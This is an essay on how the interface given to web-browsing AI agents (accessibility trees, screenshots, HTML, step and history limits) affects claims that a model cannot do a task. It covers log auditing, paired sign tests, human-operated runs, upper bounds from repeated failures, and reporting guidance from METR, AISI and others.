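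Even a complete record may contain no single step at which the run failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests this on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, where agents use software tools instead of a browser. After each step, a program checked whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failed runs had a step that made that impossible. In the other 530, the agent might, for example, have stopped before making a necessary change.

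Reviewers therefore need a rule for identifying the decisive error, and these rules differ. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) uses the first action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the agent's chance of finishing within its remaining steps, so reviewers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They also record whether the task was already complete before the agent stopped, which separates an agent that couldn't do the task from one that did it and then carried on or gave a bad final answer.

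A single label can also cover errors with different origins. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, traced 44 failures labeled "incorrect verification" to their sources. Sixteen began with a wrong decision and another sixteen with something an agent had made up. Six came from information corrupted as it passed between agents, four from a misread observation and two from faulty instructions. Better page descriptions would most obviously help with the four misread observations.

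The same study found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs. This is a stronger argument against blaming the interface than a list of categories, because the information was already in the run. However, the study covers teams of agents, so one agent may have had evidence that another never received.

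The study also found a less obvious kind of harness failure. In almost half the runs from one part of a benchmark, the final answer came from the harness rather than an agent. In the study's example, a web-browsing agent is marked as failing when the model provider's server returns an error. A log that records only the final answer and the benchmark's verdict would not show this.

Finally, a log shows only how the agent did with the interface it had. One failure type in the WebArena-Lite review is "scroll oscillation", in which an agent keeps scrolling up and down. Yang and colleagues prevented this by showing the model whole pages, but the log of an agent that scrolls can't show whether it would have found the answer on a whole page.

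## How to test and report a claim of inability

A model's failure to cancel overdue invoices is evidence only of what it can do with the interface it was given. Before reporting that the model can't do the job, an evaluator has to find out how much of the failure the interface caused. It makes sense to check the logs first, because further runs waste money if the model never received the due dates.

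### Reading the log

The evaluator should first rule out faulty checkers and broken tasks, as Dong and colleagues did in their audit. If the run really failed, the evaluator can find the step where it went wrong and check whether the model's input contained the necessary information and whether any available command expressed the right action. On the invoice page from earlier, if the accessibility tree omits the red dot, the model's input is missing information it needs. If the Cancel button has no identifier, an agent that acts by identifier has no command for clicking it.

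Such runs shouldn't count against the model under the definition of validity in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls a task valid if an agent can solve it when, and only when, it has the ability the task is meant to measure. By that definition, the invoice task is valid for an agent with screenshots but invalid for an agent with the tree, so whether a benchmark is a fair test can depend on the harness.

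An evaluator can test a claim of inability by giving a person the model's exact input and list of commands, and asking for the next action. If the person can't tell which invoice is overdue, the model probably couldn't either. This works for screenshots and short trees, but most people couldn't find the answer in 56,000 tokens of HTML even if it were there, so for HTML the evaluator should search the text for the detail.

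Many benchmarks have an oracle, a script that carries out a correct solution. *OS-Omni* has one for each of its 300 tasks. An oracle confirms that the task is possible from the starting state and that the checker accepts a correct result. But the correct actions are already written into the script, so it can succeed even if the observation omits information an agent would need.

All of this works only if the harness saved the model's exact input. Dong and colleagues say that logs should also keep tool responses, timestamps and state changes.

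A few very easy tasks are worth adding, such as "press the button labelled Accept". Zhu and colleagues note that consistent failure on easy tasks may mean the tasks are impossible. If a model can't press a named button in this harness, its failure to cancel an invoice there is almost no evidence about its ability.

### Running the tasks through two unlike interfaces

If the logs look sound, the next step is to run the same tasks through a second interface that is likely to fail for different reasons. An accessibility tree with element numbers and a full-resolution screenshot with mouse coordinates make a good pair, since the tree doesn't show colours or overlapping elements and the screenshot requires the agent to point accurately.

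Testers who compare only two similar interfaces can miss a large effect. When Enomoto and colleagues added a screenshot to the accessibility tree, GPT-5.1 at its high setting went from 55.8% to 59.7% on WorkArena. If they had tested only those two interfaces, they would have missed the much larger gain from HTML.

Any genuine success refutes the claim that the model can't do a task, even if the second harness also has a longer step limit and better error messages. To show that the page format caused the difference, the evaluator must hold those other settings constant.

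Suppose 100 tasks go through both interfaces once each. Interface A solves 40 and interface B solves 52, with this overlap:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 34 | 6 |
| A fails | 18 | 42 |

Only the 24 tasks with different outcomes help to show which interface is better. If the interfaces were equally good for this model, each of those tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The sign test asks how often 24 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6:

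p = 2 · [C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023,

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 24, and the 2 in front allows for a split in either direction. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 44 experiments.

Keeping the results for each task makes the comparison more precise. Someone who had only the totals, 40 and 52, would have to treat the two sets of runs as independent. The standard error would be 7 points and the p-value about 0.09, too weak to convince most readers. Pairing the results by task gives an estimated gain of 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 21.

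The test assumes that the tasks are independent. If the benchmark has many variants of each task type, as WorkArena does, all 18 of B's extra successes could come from just two types. In that case, the evaluator has seen B do better on only two types of task and should count types instead of tasks.

The table also doesn't prove that A's interface caused any particular failure. A task that the model solves half the time with either interface will end up in the "only B" cell in a quarter of such experiments. To draw conclusions about individual tasks, the evaluator needs to repeat those 18 tasks several times with both interfaces. The 42 tasks that the model failed with both interfaces are the natural starting point for a claim of inability.

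### Letting a person carry out the plan

For a sample of those 42, a person can do the pointing, as in the SeeAct experiments. Before each command, the model describes its next action, such as "press Save, below the email field". The person must do exactly that, even if the button is disabled, and the harness sends the model the next page as usual. If a description fits two elements, the person records the ambiguity instead of choosing the sensible one.

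Suppose a person does this for 20 of the 42 tasks and 9 now succeed. That is 45%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66% because there are only 20 tasks. Some of the 9 might have succeeded on a second attempt without help, so the evaluator should rerun the same 20 tasks without the person. If 2 succeed, and both are among the 9, then 7 tasks succeeded only with help and none succeeded only without it. A sign test gives p ≈ 0.016, which is good evidence that the model was better at planning than at clicking.

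If the person's help makes no difference, the plan is probably wrong. The harness can still be the cause, because having a person at the mouse doesn't change what the model sees. A model that never receives the red dot will plan to cancel the wrong invoice, and the person will carry out that plan.

*OS-Omni* has a version of this test that needs no person. Its harness can add numbered marks to the screenshot, which helps distinguish a model that can't locate a button from one that can't plan. The marks can also cause errors, so a failure with marks is less conclusive than a failure in the test with a person.

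### What thirty failures allow

Suppose a model fails all 30 independent runs with one interface. If its true success rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)³⁰. That probability is 5% when r ≈ 0.095, so the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is just under 10%. For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success.

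A 10% success rate may be useless to a customer and still matter to someone assessing misuse. A person who can try 20 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit is valid only if the runs are independent. With the randomness turned off, thirty runs may be nearly identical. A cancelled invoice left over from an earlier attempt can also spoil later ones, so Zhu and colleagues recommend that evaluators clean up old data before every task. Thirty runs of one task bound the success rate on that task alone. To bound the average success rate for a kind of work, evaluators can run thirty different tasks once each, provided the tasks are a fair sample of that work.

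In *OS-Omni*, Qwen 3.8 27B solved none of the 48 web tasks using screenshots alone, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 6% for similar web tasks with the same interface. This doesn't show that the model can't use websites. An older Qwen model of the same size solved some of the video tasks on WebArena-Pro, where the standard agent also receives an accessibility tree. Those tasks were different and possibly easier, so the comparison doesn't show that a tree would help the newer model, but it is a good reason to try one.

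### What a report has to state

Readers can judge a failure only if they can reconstruct what the model was shown and which actions were available to it. They need at least the following:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Page format, and which elements the software filters out | GPT-5.1 gained 17.5 points when HTML replaced the tree. A filter can also drop a disabled button that another harness would list. |
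| Viewport, the size of the browser window | It determines what a screenshot agent sees without scrolling. Many sites also collapse their menus into a single icon when the window is narrow. |
| Screenshot resolution, and any scaling by the harness or the model provider | A new image setting accompanied a 9-point rise in GPT-5.3-Codex's score. |
| Truncation: the limit, and which part of the page the harness cuts | The model can't press a button that comes after the cut. |
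| History: how many earlier pages and replies the model receives | Without them, the model may not notice that its last action did nothing. |
| Action set, and whether the model receives error messages | Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 22 fewer of 60 tasks when it lost the mouse. |
| Access to code or a command line | One line of code can replace dozens of clicks, or avoid the page altogether. |
| Step limit | Filling in a form can take a screenshot agent twice as many commands as a text agent. |
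| Reasoning budget | With HTML, GPT-5.1 scored 15 points higher at its high setting than at its low one. |

Naming the harness doesn't specify these items, because most harnesses let the user change them. Linking to the exact configuration files is better, but many readers won't open them, and a provider may shrink images, which the files wouldn't show.

A typical weak claim of inability reads:

> "Model X cannot cancel overdue invoices online."

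An adequate version is much longer:

> "Model X did not cancel the overdue invoice in any of 30 independent runs with a filtered accessibility tree, or in any of 30 with unscaled 1,920 by 1,080 screenshots and mouse coordinates. Each result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The model's input contained the due dates in all 60 runs. We then carried out the model's stated intentions by hand in 20 new screenshot runs, and one succeeded. In every run, we allowed 60 steps, kept the full history and used the highest reasoning setting. We did not test the model with access to code or after fine-tuning."

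An appendix can hold the filter rules and the list of commands. The single success when a person operated the mouse shows that the model sometimes produces a workable plan. A press release that changed "did not" to "cannot" would contradict the evaluator's own evidence.

### What published guidance asks for

METR (2024) gives the most detailed advice on elicitation, in guidelines written with general autonomous capabilities in mind. It asks evaluators to develop their harness on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. If they have several versions of the harness, they should use the one that scores highest. They should also read every test run in which the agent fell short and describe why. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

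METR sorts failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures, such as those caused by a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that would work for nearly all tasks. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix for the task at hand that may not help, or may do harm, on other tasks. Evaluators should either fix all spurious failures and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. For tradeoffs, they may do the same, or make a reasonable effort to fix them on the development tasks and accept any that remain.

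When a browsing tool leaves out an essential part of one particular page, METR classes the omission as a tradeoff rather than a bug, because a special rule for that page wouldn't help with the next site. How an evaluator counts the resulting failures can change the score a great deal. Suppose 10 of the 42 tasks unsolved with either interface were impossible with B for this reason. B's score is 52% if the failures stand, 58% if the evaluator sets those tasks aside, and 62% if they count as successes. Letting them stand is reasonable if the goal is to learn how the agent would do on unfamiliar websites, but those ten failures are not evidence that the model lacks an ability.

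Counting spurious failures as successes may overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly classify some real failures as spurious, as METR acknowledges in its *autonomy evals guide*. Fixing the page and rerunning the task avoids both overestimating and underestimating the model, though it takes more work. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

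METR's guidelines mention browsing tools, vision and truncation, so an evaluator who follows them will have to think about the interface. But their list of what the final report should contain covers failures, red flags and declarations, not the page format.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives similar advice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, and check that the model has suitable tools. They also share negative results with one another, which should reduce repeated tests with interfaces already known to be poor. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Its summary of the protocol discusses prompts, tools and agent scaffolds (software that guides a model's steps), but not the form in which a model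 receives a web page.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they say would be fairly easy to extend to other fields. They note that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor elicitation. In their summary checklist, they ask for the exact model version, the number of runs, results from alternative testing conditions and a description of elicitation "in sufficient detail". For a browsing test, a second interface would be an obvious alternative condition, and a sufficient description would have to include the page format. But the summary checklist doesn't specify either, so a company could mark the elicitation item complete after describing only its prompts.

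One item on the same checklist is a statement of what result would prove the conclusion wrong, and adding one would improve most claims of inability. In the invoice example, the evaluator could promise to withdraw the claim if any ordinary interface gave a success rate above 20%.

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for people who build or choose benchmarks. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and limitations in the reporting of results in all ten. Its checks on tools and environments cover software versions, rate limits, leftover data and access to the answers, but not what the agent sees, even though the definition of a valid task depends on it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which applies the checklist to research agents, addresses the reporting checks partly by releasing the evaluation harness and reporting how much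 results vary between runs. Readers can look up the interface in a released harness if they know where to look.

European rules are more general. According to *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the systemic risk in question. An evaluation that relied on a browser tool that hides half the page would be hard to call state of the art, but this wording still leaves the company and the regulator to work out which interfaces count.

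Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators register their plan before running any tests and report every departure from it. For browsing agents, the plan would name the interfaces. This prevents an evaluator from trying five interfaces and publishing only the best result. It also prevents publishing only the worst result, which is a bigger worry for claims of inability because a company that wants to show its model is safe has a reason to do so.

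*OS-Omni* calls most directly for reporting the interface. Its recommended fields include the observation mode, action mode, run configuration, and share of invalid runs and timeouts. It also requires tables to separate results from screenshots, trees, combinations of the two, and marks. The list doesn't include resolution or reasoning budget, so readers have to find them in the configuration.

### Whether everyone should use the same interface

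*OS-Omni* nevertheless uses screenshots alone for its main results, because they are available on every platform it covers. It treats trees as an input for diagnosis and for experiments that change one component at a time. A fixed interface also stops developers from gaining a few points by choosing a favourable harness. If every new model came with a new interface, nobody could tell whether the models or the harnesses were improving.

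But even when a fixed interface makes scores comparable over time, the trend can fail to reflect the ability that readers care about. In 2024, GPT-4o scored far lower from plain screenshots than with text or marks, while some newer models do well from screenshots alone. A screenshot benchmark run over those years would show a steep rise, partly because models got better at pointing. Someone who read the whole rise as progress in planning would overestimate that progress.

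An interface may also be only partly fixed. *OS-Omni* sends screenshots on every platform, but desktop agents reply with short Python programs, Android agents with commands for a device-control tool, and iOS agents with a structured description of a single tap or swipe. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.4% of the Linux tasks and 41.7% of the iOS tasks. People scored about 75% on both, so the iOS tasks aren't simply harder. *OS-Omni* attributes such gaps to a lack of robustness across platforms, which is probably partly right, but the difference in commands could also contribute.

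The history setting can also cast doubt on a claim of inability. By default, an *OS-Omni* agent receives the current screenshot and its three most recent steps. A price it reads at step 10 is gone from its input by step 14 unless it keeps copying the price into its notes. People needed an average of 67.5 steps for these tasks. *OS-Omni* lists lost information among the most common errors and concludes that agents must get better at keeping track of a task. A longer history might fix some of those errors without changing the model.

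The most practical objection to testing a second interface is cost, since it doubles the number of runs and running a large benchmark once can cost hundreds of dollars. But the evaluator doesn't have to repeat every task. In the example with 100 tasks, interface A failed on 60, and B solved 18 of those. Trying B on a random 20 of the 60 would have had a more than 99.9% chance of producing at least one success, which would be enough to refute the claim that the model can't do any of the tasks A failed. The sample would give only a rough estimate of B's success rate on those tasks, since 6 successes in 20 would leave a range of about 15% to 52%. It also couldn't show which interface is better overall, because it would leave out the six tasks that only A solves.

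### Matching the interface to the question

Someone who wants to know how well a product works should test the interface that customers get. If the company's browser tool omits the Cancel button from what it shows the model, customers can't use the product to cancel invoices, even if the model could have done so from a screenshot. "This product cannot cancel invoices" is then a fair statement, and testing a second interface is useful only to the engineers who have to fix the problem. The claim needs to be retested after the tool is updated, even if the model stays the same.

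A comparison of models needs a common interface, and a second one on at least a sample of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. GPT-5 ranks first with one of the two browser harnesses on Princeton's leaderboard and sixth with the other, so a ranking from either alone would mostly help a buyer decide which harness to pair with which model. Where developers recommend different interfaces, a separate table can show each model's results with the one its developer recommends. *OS-Omni*, for example, lets desktop agents write simple loops of mouse and keyboard actions but does not let them run shell commands or control an application from inside. These rules test the models on the same terms, but they exclude much of the code-based interface that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra.

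To put an upper bound on risk, evaluators need to test the model with the strongest interface that a realistic attacker could build, including code, a command line and any freely available element detector. METR's guidelines also cover attackers who have stolen the model. AISI adds that attackers differ in skill, knowledge and computing power, so the right harness depends on whether the attacker is a lone amateur or a well-funded group. A fixed screenshot interface is useful for measuring trends but a poor choice for bounding risk, because an attacker has no reason to use only that interface.

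Evaluators can add a safety margin to allow for better elicitation than their own. METR asks them to declare that they believe the margin is large enough, and suggests checking that belief afterwards by having another team try to beat the score. If the second team raises it from 5% to 30% just by changing how the page is presented to the model, the margin was too small and the original claim of inability no longer holds.
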